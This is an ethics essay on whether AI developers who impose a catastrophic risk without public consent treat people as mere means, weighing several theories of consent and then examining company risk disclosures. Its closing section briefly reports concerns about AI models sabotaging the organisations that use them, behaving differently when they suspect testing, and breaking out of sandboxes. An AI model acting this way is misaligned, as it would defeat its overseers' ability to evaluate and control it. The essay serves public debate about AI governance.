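People who dislike AI can refuse to use it by cancelling their subscriptions or choosing an accountant who works without it. In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill said that people who really mistrust their tap water boil it or buy bottled water, and that people who mistrust drug companies can try other remedies. She thought such choices were better evidence of whom people trust than their answers to pollsters.

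These refusals work because people who don't use the product avoid the danger, just as bad tap water can't poison someone who never drinks it. But a catastrophe caused by AI would also harm people who had never used it, so someone who has never touched a computer runs the same 5% risk as the developer's best customer. Nor can they move away from the risk, as they might from a chemical plant.

O'Neill recognised that there is "no way of opting out" of public goods or public harms, and that where people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. The monk's quiet life therefore does not show that he accepts the risk. But O'Neill also said that expressions of mistrust are easy to make when people do not have to act on them, so if the monk told a pollster that he wanted all AI research stopped, that would not show very much either.

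People who boycott the product cannot escape the risk by themselves. Developers need customers, but one customer in a hundred million provides only a hundred-millionth of the revenue, and investors can easily make up the difference. A boycott large enough to stop the project would also stop it for everyone who wanted it to continue.

### Eight billion vetoes

The main difficulty with the argument is that if everyone exposed to a risk from AI could veto the project, one refusal would stop it for all eight billion people. A patient who refuses an operation, by contrast, stops only her own. As O'Neill says in her 2003 article, patients who can ask for more information and withdraw their consent have in effect a veto over what is done. Other patients can usually accept this, because they can still have their own treatment.

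Someone would certainly refuse. If only one person in a million objected, that would still be 8,000 people. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

Häggström accepts that this is a serious problem. He writes that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth. With anything less than a veto, some people will be affected without having consented. He cites a 2006 article by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that "informed consent" is then the wrong name, because individuals have no right to opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical notion does not seem well suited to engineering projects with consequences for a whole society.

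Giving everyone a veto should worry critics of AI companies as much as it worries the companies, because it would also stop any law that restrained those companies. A developer could veto a ban on its own project, and so could a patient who hoped that AI would find a cure for her disease. If both building the system and banning it required everyone's agreement, neither could go ahead. Even if a ban only leaves people as they are, the patient could object that she would still be ill.

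A veto seems natural in the taxi partly because refusing does so little harm. Suppose a coach is carrying sixty people, one of them has had a heart attack, and the only hospital is across the canal. Fifty-nine people want to jump and one does not. It is no longer obvious that a single objection settles the matter, though perhaps the driver should still wait for the bridge.

O'Neill's wording is "avert or modify", but a developer cannot modify its plan to exempt one dissenter from the risk. In other cases, a dissenter may not need the power to stop a plan if she can change it enough to protect herself. The taxi driver, for example, could let a reluctant passenger out and then jump with the others. A developer could do more testing or build a smaller system, which might lower the risk from 5% to 3%, but the risk would be 3% for everybody. The objector would again have decided for the whole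 world, and if she had wanted no risk at all, she would still not have got that.

People also disagree about how much risk is too much. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, which is far below the risk he takes whenever he crosses a street. Presumably nobody needs his permission for that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development. His own is 2%, because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no number for his own, but says it is well below the current risk, which he thinks is well into double-digit percentages.

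Aaronson is entitled to accept a 2% risk of extinction, but a developer that adopted his figure would be applying it to everyone else. Among eight billion people, that risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Accepting a 2% risk from one model also does not mean accepting it from every later model. Häggström warns that if each new model brings its own 2% risk, the probabilities accumulate, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, this happens at the thirty-fifth release.

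Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, raises the same difficulty, and Häggström thinks it is perhaps the closest analogy in the literature. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and nobody on Earth could opt out of the effects. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of geoengineering guidelines, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, doubts that anyone could get explicit consent from every person alive and points out that it is impossible to get it from future generations.

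Wong calls it "an unwarranted leap" to infer that people cannot consent to geoengineering because they cannot directly decide on it. He describes two other models of consent. Implied consent is inferred from people's decisions about similar risks, while hypothetical consent depends on what they would agree to under certain conditions. An AI developer could try to appeal to either model.

Neither implied nor hypothetical consent would help the developer much, and Wong himself gives most of the reasons. Implied consent requires a technology of similar risk that people have already accepted, and it is hard to think of one with a 5% chance of killing everyone. It also lets experts decide for other people by declaring that two risks are alike. With hypothetical consent, nobody has actually agreed. If the values behind the imagined agreement are what justify the project, the developer might as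 well appeal to those values directly. O'Neill's objection to rational consent also applies to hypothetical consent.

### Water boards and AI companies

O'Neill's own work on public health supports the reply to the argument. Her 2003 article calls informed consent procedures "useless for selecting public health policies". Water purity, food safety rules and quarantine cannot vary with each household's preferences. *Informed consent and public health* (O'Neill 2004) argues that public health provision is a public good, so a model based on individual choice cannot be extended to it. *Informed Compulsion*, a university course blog, quotes her as calling it "an illusory assumption" that all medical provision could be organised by individual consent.

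Vaccination shows how one person's choice to refuse can affect others. O'Neill writes that some parents in Britain refused to vaccinate their children and ran little or no risk in doing so, because other people's vaccinated children protected theirs. As the proportion of children given the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell, that protection weakened, including for babies too young to be vaccinated.

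A developer could use these examples to argue that the level of catastrophic risk from AI, like the purity of the water, has to be the same for everyone, so somebody must choose it for everyone. Hardly anyone thinks a water board treats people as mere means by adding chlorine without giving each person a veto, and the developer could say it would be unreasonable to hold AI companies to a higher standard.

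The first part of this seems right to me, and it defeats the individual veto. But it doesn't show that the company may choose the level. In O'Neill's examples, that decision belongs to a public authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* notes that protecting the health of populations often involves coordinated government action, and gives the US Environmental Protection Agency as an example. Voters can replace the government that runs such an agency, but they can't vote out a company's directors. In her lectures, O'Neill suggested judging systems of accountability by asking to whom they make people accountable, and for what. A company's directors are accountable to its investors for its success, among other things, but most of the people they might kill are not investors.

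Private companies supply water in England, and private airlines fly over people who have never bought a ticket, but both operate within limits that public authorities have set. The company's being private is therefore not the whole trouble. If a legislature had debated the danger from AI and allowed developers to run a risk of one in a million, a developer that stayed within the limit could fairly say that the decision was not its own. A legislature's silence on a danger it had never discussed would be no better than the tacit consent that O'Neill distrusts in individuals.

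Water also has to have some level of purity, and the authority that sets it is trying to protect people from harm, whereas nobody has to build a dangerous AI system. The risk exists only if someone does, so the developer looks more like a factory polluting the water upstream than like the water authority. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good, since nobody can have it unless everyone does. O'Neill's reasoning could therefore justify a compulsory limit on developers, even without each developer's consent.

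Developers may answer that they are in a race, and that if one of them stopped, another would build the system anyway. A public refusal directed at one company might then not stop the system from being built. Häggström says this reasoning explains what the companies do but does not automatically excuse it. The race may limit what a single company can achieve by stopping, but it does not prevent the company from asking people whether they want it to take part, or from acting on their answers.

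*All for One and One for All* (Berg, 2012) examines government power in American public health and finds no single "public health exception" to informed consent. Each reason for dispensing with individual consent has its own limits. A theory that justifies vaccinating health workers without their consent may not justify doing the same to the general public, and a utilitarian may find that a voluntary scheme gets more people vaccinated than a compulsory one. Under all of them, Berg says, people must still be informed even when they have no right to choose. A developer that relied on public health to answer the argument that the public cannot refuse would therefore have to disclose what it keeps secret.

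An emergency might justify acting without consent. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that the consent of states and their citizens to solar geoengineering "is not absolute" and can be overridden. They write as the climate crisis worsens and action to deal with it remains slow. AI developers could make a similar argument from Aaronson's hope that AI will rescue humanity from other dangers. But a company that stands to profit from the rescue is badly placed to judge whether the emergency is serious enough to justify that.

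### Voting instead of a veto

Häggström wants a collective decision in place of the individual veto. He says that AI companies should not proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent", even if there were no catastrophe, because their plans are likely to cause havoc in the labour market and transform all aspects of society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. In 2025 he thought that neither condition had been met.

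According to Truthdig, Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". Truthdig says OpenAI never did this, and that its board consists mostly of current and former executives. Truthdig accuses Altman of lying, but he may have been describing a real plan that OpenAI later dropped.

If we apply O'Neill's condition to each person separately, voting does not meet it. One voter in a hundred million will almost never avert anything by voting no, and requiring that each voter be able to would bring back the individual veto. It seems better to ask whether the people affected can refuse together. The second step of the argument would then be that people cannot avert or modify developers' plans, either individually or through any institution that answers to them. If that is true, developers cannot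 object that a veto for everyone would be absurd, because the argument does not require one.

The vote would have to bind the developer. If the directors held a referendum, lost it and built the system anyway, the voters would have had no more power than people who sign a petition. Even a binding vote would be only a substitute for consent, because someone who votes no and loses has not agreed to anything. Hansson would presumably still object to calling it informed consent.

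People in other countries would not get to vote. Häggström expects regulation to begin in the United States, where the leading companies are, but only about 4% of the world's population lives there. If Americans voted by 55% to 45% to accept a 5% risk, the majority would be accepting it for billions of people abroad as well as for the Americans who voted against it. *The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a set of course notes, argues similarly that no decision to alter the climate deliberately is permissible unless it represents all the people of the world, and that it would be wrong to change the climate of poor countries without their consent even if they benefited. The notes add that a just democratic procedure for such a decision would be very difficult to design. Wong describes a proposal to rely on legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.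 For a risk to the whole world, those institutions would have to be much more inclusive than a national parliament.

Children have more years of life to lose than adults do. Parents can vote with their children in mind, just as they consent to operations on their behalf, but a parent's interests may differ from a child's. A father with a terminal illness might reasonably gamble on a system that could cure him, while his healthy six-year-old daughter would do better to wait.

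Outvoted adults are a harder case. We normally expect the losers of an election to accept the result partly because they can try to reverse it at the next one, and after a catastrophe there may be no next election. But the majority would be risking their own lives too, unlike a majority that votes to bury nuclear waste under someone else's village. A parliament that declares war also endangers citizens who opposed the war, and few people think each of them should have had a veto. So a majority can perhaps accept some risk of death on behalf of people who voted against it, but not necessarily any risk. Wong notes that legitimate institutions can make illegitimate decisions, and a 51% vote to accept a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would probably be one.

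## Objections to the test and rival accounts of consent

Both arguments against AI developers assume that acting on a maxim is wrong if the people affected have no chance to refuse it. Several philosophers reject this, because people often do harmless or even admirable things to others who have no chance to refuse. If these critics are right, a developer could admit that nobody could refuse its 5% risk and still deny that it had treated anyone as a mere means.

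### Rescue, arrest and self-defence

The philosopher Samuel Kerstein gives the example of a passer-by who performs CPR on a jogger lying unconscious in a park after collapsing. The jogger can neither agree to this nor refuse it, so O'Neill's test seems to condemn the passer-by, yet hardly anyone would say he did wrong. Arrests raise a similar problem for the test, because a conscious suspect can object but the officer will handcuff him anyway.

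Pallikkathayil, in her 2010 article "Deriving Morality from Politics", adds that Kant permitted force in some situations. Kahn lists her four examples: defending oneself, compelling others to leave the state of nature and live under common laws, enforcing those laws, and punishing criminals. If the possible-consent reading forbids all of these, it misinterprets Kant, and Pallikkathayil thinks it is also mistaken about morality.

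*Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly* quotes Parfit's counterexample about deception. A man knows that unless he lies to his friend, she will realise that Brown has committed a murder. She could not hide this belief from Brown, who would then murder her too. Parfit concluded that deception and coercion are often wrong, but not because they make consent impossible.

The lie and the rescue are probably the easiest cases for O'Neill. Kahn (2022), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, distinguishes accounts of possible consent based on the agent's maxim from those based on the condition of the person affected. He uses another of Kerstein's examples, in which a passenger asks a cab driver to take him to the airport, unaware that a hypnotist has left the driver unable to refuse any request. The driver cannot refuse, but the passenger's maxim leaves room for refusal if he would have looked for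 another cab had the driver said no. Kahn thinks O'Neill's account is based on the maxim, so the example does not count against it.

The same reply seems to work for the jogger. If the passer-by would stop when she came round and told him to, her collapse, rather than his maxim, prevents her from refusing. Parfit's friend could have told the man years ago never to lie to her, even to save her life. If he would have respected that, his maxim allows her to refuse too. However, O'Neill's wording is about whether people "can avert or modify the action", which sounds more like a fact about them than about the agent, though she may have had both in mind.

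Pallikkathayil also asked whether a different notion of consent would do better. In her example, a murderer who asks permission to shoot and ignores the answer meets only the weak version of possible consent. A second notion, meaningful consent, also requires the agent to act on the answer, as O'Neill's standard already does. Kahn points out that Pallikkathayil's complaints conflict. If O'Neill's standard is weak enough for the murderer to pass, it does not forbid all force, so self-defence and arrest are no longer counterexamples. If it is the stronger standard, she gains nothing by distinguishing the two notions.

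The stronger standard makes the arrest look worse, though, because the officer presses on after hearing a no.

Against the examples of force, Kahn appeals to O'Neill's restriction to fundamental maxims and to the need for some force to make consent possible.

He could have given a simpler account of self-defence. If a woman hits a man only while he is trying to strangle her, he can stop the blows by letting go. This gives the attacker more control over what she does to him than most people have over what the police do to them.

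The arrest is a harder case. A guilty suspect could have avoided it by obeying the law, but an innocent man whom a witness has misidentified could not, and the officer may still be right to arrest him. Kahn would first answer that the officer's fundamental maxim is something like upholding the law. The innocent man can accept that maxim, since he would call the same police if someone broke into his house.

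But that answer could excuse almost anybody. If the officer's maxim is to uphold the law, and not to handcuff people who object, a developer might say that its maxim is to cure diseases, which nobody objects to, and not to run a 5% risk of killing people who object. O'Neill's warning against describing one's intentions too favorably doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the officer can foresee the handcuffs at least as well as the developer can foresee the risk.

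Kahn's other answer does distinguish the two cases. Without police and courts, armed people would dictate the terms of many transactions, so some force against suspects makes it possible for everyone, including suspects, to refuse. A 5% risk of extinction does not make refusal easier for anyone, and extinction would leave nobody to consent. A developer could claim that its system will protect people from someone else's more dangerous one, but it would need to show that this is true and that the protection requires so large a risk.

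So Kahn's defence largely succeeds against these counterexamples, but the appeal to fundamental maxims does less of the work than he suggests.

Kahn no longer thinks that Kant's prohibition is about consent. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, he argues partly from translation. Kant says the lender cannot possibly *einstimmen* to the borrower's way of treating him. Translators usually write "agree", but Kahn thinks "align" or "attune" would be closer. He collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and finds that "consent" would be strained or nonsensical in sixteen of them. He now doubts that Kant had any necessary and sufficient conditions for using someone merely as a means. He thinks one has to judge each case from the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture, and that consent may be part of the explanation.

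A principle can be right even if Kant didn't hold it. Kahn's example of servile people is more troublesome for O'Neill, because it does not depend on Kant's German. A woman who thinks very little of herself might agree to whatever her employer proposes, however degrading. If he would drop any proposal that she refused, his maxim passes O'Neill's test. O'Neill can reply that treating someone as a mere means is only one way of wronging her, but many people would want to say that he uses her.

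### Principled autonomy and open coercion

In her later work on medicine, O'Neill based informed consent on a different idea, which she called principled autonomy. *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'*, an article on mental health apps, explains that she thought the usual idea of patient autonomy was too individualistic, because it tends to mean only a right to information and a right to decide. She drew instead on Kant's idea of autonomy as self-legislation. Roughly, people act with principled autonomy when they act on principles that everyone could adopt.

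Wilson objects that principled autonomy cannot explain why coercion is wrong. It can perhaps explain why deception is wrong, since lies stop working once everybody expects them. But threatening people with a gun still works even if everybody does it. O'Neill might reply that people cannot coerce others while being coerced, so not everyone could act on a principle of coercion. Yet someone who is robbed on Monday may rob someone else on Tuesday, and it is hard to find a contradiction in everyone's coercing people whenever they can.

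If Wilson is right, the argument that the public cannot refuse loses one possible basis. Like the mugger, a developer that announces its 5% risk and ignores the public's answer does not rely on anyone's ignorance. O'Neill's 1985 explanation, that coercion is wrong because it leaves people no choice between consent and dissent, would have to be convincing without appeal to principled autonomy.

The developer may have a weaker defence than the mugger, however. If every company ran an independent 5% risk of killing everyone, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after the fourteenth. A company that takes such a risk for future profits is relying on most others not to take it. So principled autonomy might rule out gambling with extinction even if it cannot rule out mugging.

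### Actual consent

Kleingeld thinks O'Neill's test covers too much. Someone whose maxim is never to help others might let a man drown while he shouts for help. The drowning man cannot agree to that maxim, but the person on the bank is not using him for anything. Kleingeld's own account says that one person uses another merely as a means if and only if:

1. the agent uses the other person as a means to the agent's own ends;
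2. the agent does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use depend on the other's consent;
3. the consent in question is genuine and actual, and it is consent to the specific use that the agent wants to make of the other person.

The second condition is about how the agent reasons, so it isn't enough that the other person happens to agree. Kleingeld imagines her genocidal dictator deciding to experiment only on volunteers because she finds this funny. The dictator still uses them merely as means, since she would choose the loudest protesters if she felt like it. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, describes the opposite case. A careful medical researcher accepts only volunteers, but one subject's identical twin tricks her by consenting in his place. The researcher has not used that subject merely as a means, even though he never agreed.

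Kleingeld differs most from O'Neill on the third condition. An employer might have a maxim of offering fair terms, which nearly anyone could accept. He still must not put a woman to work until she takes the job, and she may prefer another job with better pay. Similarly, people who liked an AI company's general policy would not, just by liking it, have agreed to any particular project.

Kleingeld first argued that the rescuer does not use the jogger, because his end is to save her life and his means is CPR. Kleingeld blames some of the confusion on two English translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, who wrote "treat" where Kant wrote "use". Her critics were not satisfied, since the rescuer can hardly give CPR without using the jogger's body. Kleingeld has since added that he may presume consent, because people who suddenly collapse generally want to go on living. A living will could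 defeat that presumption, and presumed consent would not cover posting photographs of himself giving her CPR.

Her answer about arrest is only a sketch. She says that Kant's later political writings base state coercion partly on citizens' actual consent to their laws. On this view, the burglar has consented to the law against burglary, even though he has not agreed to be arrested. This applies only if he is what Kant called an active citizen, a category that excluded women and servants.

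### Consent as release from a duty

Melissa Seymour Fahmy thinks that O'Neill and Kleingeld both read too much into the false promise. Taking someone's money is the kind of act that the owner's consent makes permissible, so it is natural for Kant to mention consent there. It does not follow that consent matters everywhere. Her duty-based account sets two conditions for using a person merely as a means. Both are necessary, and together they are sufficient:

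1. the agent uses the person as a means;
2. in doing so, the agent violates a duty owed to that person, which may be either consent-sensitive or consent-insensitive.

Fahmy takes the idea of a consent-sensitive duty from the legal theorist Victor Tadros. Someone typically has such a duty when she owes it to another person not to do something, he can release her by consenting, and she wrongs him only if she does it without his consent. Massages and boxing matches involve duties of this kind. Consent cannot release anyone from a consent-insensitive duty. Fahmy argues that the duty not to kill a willing victim for one's own ends is consent-insensitive, as is the duty not to treat people with disrespect.

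Fahmy's account handles most of the examples well. The passer-by who gives CPR violates no duty to the jogger, and an officer who stays within the limits of her job violates no duty either. The account also explains Pallikkathayil's example of someone who looks out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats. The observer uses the pedestrians to decide how to dress, and they have no say in it. Kahn says that if one of them signals to her to stop, she should at most stop looking at that person. But the others have had no chance to refuse, and it would be absurd to conclude that she uses them as mere means. Fahmy can say that the observer owes the pedestrians no duty not to look, unless people in public have some claim to privacy.

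One must know what people owe each other before applying Fahmy's account. She accepts this and compares it to wrongful coercion, which one also cannot identify without knowing the rights and obligations of the people involved. This is reasonable, but it makes her account less useful in an argument. O'Neill's test is supposed to help people find out what they must not do, whereas Fahmy's account will not persuade a developer that denies owing the public anything.

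Pallikkathayil's alternative also depends on the law. On her view, one person treats another as a mere means by violating her rights or denying her equal standing, and rights become determinate only within a state. The right not to be killed was already largely determinate before AI companies existed, even if a developer might point out that no law sets how much risk such a company may impose.

A last alternative is the rational-consent principle that Parfit attributed to Kant, which forbids any act that the people affected could not rationally consent to. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* quotes Parfit as saying that whether they could rationally consent depends partly on the benefits and burdens that the act and its alternatives would bring to them and to others.

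### The 5% risk under the four accounts

Suppose two developers each run the same 5% risk of killing everyone. One publishes the figure and goes ahead whatever people say. The other hides the figure because it expects legislators to stop the project if they find out.

Both developers fail O'Neill's test. The open developer would override a refusal, and the secretive one's plan works only while people do not know about it.

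Kant's formula concerns using people, and philosophers disagree about whether endangering someone merely as a side effect counts as using them. Kleingeld's and Fahmy's accounts apply only to people the agent uses, whereas O'Neill's test applies to anyone the action affects.

Kleingeld discusses a mine whose chemical run-off poisons a neighbour's well. If the owner deliberately treats the neighbour's property as a convenient dump, he uses her merely as a means. If he acts from indifference, he does not use her, but he still violates the Formula of Humanity by failing to promote the humanity in her as an end. Kleingeld also considers speeding for fun strictly wrong, even though the driver isn't using anyone. AI developers look more like the indifferent owner or the speeding driver, because bystanders serve no purpose in their plans. On Kleingeld's account, they would probably wrong the bystanders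 without using them merely as means.

Customers are different because the developers do use them, to make money. Kleingeld says people give genuine consent to being used only if they know what end they are serving. A baker need not tell his customers that he is saving for a boat. But if he were saving for a project with a 5% chance of killing them, they would have a strong complaint if he didn't tell them. The secretive developer therefore probably treats its customers as mere means, while the open one may not.

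Fahmy's account gives a similar result for a different reason. If developers owe people a duty not to expose them to such a risk without their consent, both developers violate it. The secretive developer could not even obtain a valid release from this duty, since valid consent requires understanding. But a developer that violates the duty uses people merely as means only if it also uses them.

The rational-consent principle is the most favourable to developers. A man with a terminal illness might rationally accept a 5% risk for the chance of a cure. It is less clear that a healthy child could, especially if waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 1%. Parfit, however, thought that a man could rationally agree to die to save five strangers. Hiding the figure does not change whether the risk is worth taking, but it is another thing the developer does to people, and they would have to be able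 to consent rationally to that too.

| Account | Disclosed risk that nobody can refuse | Concealed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Possible consent | Mere means, because the developer would override a refusal | Mere means, because the plan depends on ignorance |
| Actual consent | Probably wrong, but mere means only for people the developer uses | The same for bystanders; customers are probably mere means |
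| Duty-based | Wrong if developers owe a duty not to impose the risk; mere means only for people they also use | The same, and nobody can give a valid release |
| Rational consent | Wrong if anyone exposed could not rationally accept the risk | The same, and also wrong if they could not rationally accept the concealment |

Kleingeld and Fahmy disagree with O'Neill mainly about what to call the wrong done to bystanders. If a developer told everyone the odds, they all refused, and it built the system anyway, only the rational-consent principle could permit what it did.

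### Do the counterexamples reach AI developers?

The counterexamples show that acting on people who cannot refuse is sometimes permissible, but none of them is much like building dangerous AI. The jogger is dying and cannot answer, whereas a developer could ask most of the people at risk from AI. The suspect is dealing with a public official enforcing the law, and the strangler started the fight. A glance from a window does the pedestrians no harm.

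The AI case depends on whether people can release others from the duty not to expose them to lethal risk. It seems they can. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 5% chance of killing the patient if the patient agrees to it, but not if the patient refuses. The same goes for a mountain guide taking a client up a dangerous ridge. This is the pattern Tadros describes. For duties of this kind, Fahmy agrees that consent, or the lack of it, is highly relevant, and she doubts that O'Neill's test would give any false positives.

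Some lethal risks may be too great, or their purpose too trivial, for consent to excuse them. If Fahmy is right that nobody may kill a willing victim for his own ends, then perhaps nobody may organise a game of Russian roulette among willing players either. This limit on consent would not help a developer, because if its 5% risk were one of these, imposing it would be wrong even with everyone's agreement.

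Babies do resemble the jogger, since nobody can ask them. Kleingeld's presumption that unconscious people want to go on living is a good reason to give CPR, but hardly a reason to impose a 5% risk of death. A developer might answer, correctly, that everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves a great deal. But a healthy baby with eighty years ahead of her is not in the jogger's position, and she can wait for a safer system.

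The duty also cannot forbid every lethal risk that someone has not accepted, because every driver imposes a small one on pedestrians, and it would be absurd to give each pedestrian a veto. The duty might begin only above some level of risk, or people might consent to a limit together through their laws, as Kleingeld thinks citizens consent to the force that police use. A developer would have a good defence if it could show that its system was no more dangerous to anyone than ordinary traffic. But that defence depends on the risk being small, so a developer with a 5% risk cannot use it.

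## What AI developers disclose and what they withhold

The developer in the earlier example had an estimate of 5%, which it could publish, soften or hide. Real developers rarely publish a numerical probability of catastrophe. They describe the risk in words such as "low", so readers have to guess what odds a company is accepting.

### Grades without numbers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes more about catastrophic risk than most of its competitors. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) grades four dangers. It calls the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the organisations using them "very low but not negligible", and gives the same grade to the risk that they would help people with few resources make known chemical or biological weapons. It grades the risk from automating research "very low". It grades help with new weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19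 did, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

The sabotage grade has since become worse. In a report on Mythos Preview, a more capable model introduced in the spring, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document reporting the company's tests of the model, still described the risk from a later model, Fable 5, as very low. Three weeks later, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised the grade to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explained that the company had raised the grade because disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger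 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the same grade for the version that followed in November.

Readers can tell from this that Anthropic thinks the risk has gone up, or at least is less sure that the risk is tiny, but not whether it has gone from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 5%. In the February report's one numerical example, Anthropic wrote that it was giving priority to forms of sabotage that could cause a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but it did not give the likelihood before the increase. A 2% chance would become 3%, and a 20% chance would become 30%.

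Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through something like a formula from the August report in his AI newsletter. Anthropic divides the risk into parts and treats each part as the probability that some form of misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. It then describes these quantities in words instead of numbers. Anthropic calls severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely", and the harm from it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take these to mean 2% and 60%, which leaves a 0.8% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 75%, which leaves 0.025%. The first reader's figure is more than thirty times the second's.

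Anthropic could reply that a precise number would be made up. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung gave this reply some support in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They thought estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable, and recommended that companies base decisions mainly on what a model can do. They also worried that a numerical limit would tempt companies to make their estimates artificially low, much as O'Neill worried about bland references. But they still wanted companies to state how much risk they would accept, as other industries do. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000, and a 5% yearly risk would be 500 times that limit.

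The people who run AI companies have given numerical estimates of the risk more readily when speaking for themselves. In October 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent". At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said at a conference in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10% or 20% or something like that".

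Amodei's 25% is compatible with his company's "very low". He was talking about AI in general, over no stated period, and "really, really badly" may include outcomes short of extinction. Mowshowitz notes that the August grade covers only present models. Someone can reasonably believe both that each model is very unlikely to cause a disaster and that continued AI development might well cause one. But Anthropic publishes a risk grade for each model, while the estimate for AI in general comes from its chief executive's remarks on stage, with no reasoning that an outsider could check.

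Outsiders have been able to check some of the grades. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received an unredacted version of an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. But after seeing some non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support the February grade of "very low" for automated research. This is close to what O'Neill asks for, since an independent assessor looked at the evidence and publicly disagreed.

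The assessor still worked on the company's terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's comments on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

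The evidence developers disclose may also be too weak to support their conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the discussion site *LessWrong*, argues that the card is more reassuring than its evidence justifies, partly because AI models very like the one under assessment did some of the judging. Anthropic itself has pointed out another weakness. According to Help Net Security, the two models Anthropic released in November more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which makes it harder, even for the company, to predict how they will behave outside tests.

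### Models that outsiders have not heard of

AI companies use new models themselves before they sell them. Anthropic wrote in February that it had given Opus 4.6, like its other frontier models, to its own staff first. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported in September that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering inside Anthropic at any given time. The company said that Claude now "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Claude leads a task when it takes it from a general instruction to a finished result while a human mainly reviews and approves.

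Developers may never release some models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had revealed Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest public model. The company intended Model 2 for internal use only. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But on the company's general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he puts at about a month of progress.

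Outsiders waited at least thirty days to learn about Model 2, since the August report covers events only up to 15 July. They could wait much longer to learn about the next model, because Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. If its staff had begun using another model on 16 July, and the company had mentioned it nowhere else, the public might not have heard of it until mid-February 2027, seven months later.

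The speed-up from such models is even harder for outsiders to see. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate METR published in early November that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's own threshold for concern was twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. If the two figures measure the same thing, METR's central estimate falls just below the threshold and much of its range lies above it. Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz thinks it had. Without METR's estimate, the public would have had little reason to suspect that the matter was open to dispute.

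A company can also reveal what a model can do without releasing it. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made available to anyone outside the company. Mathematicians can check the proofs, so the manuscripts are better evidence of the model's ability than a company's own test scores. But they are no evidence of how the model would behave if someone gave it access to a bank's computers.

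In a restricted release, the company announces the model and says who may use it. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that OpenAI had limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Most people cannot try these models, but they can read that the models exist and why access is limited. They can also read accounts from people outside the company that sells the model, such as Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the rate at which his team discovered vulnerabilities in Firefox.

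AI companies disclose some alarming findings. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A company determined to keep the public calm would presumably have left that out.

### How long the public waited

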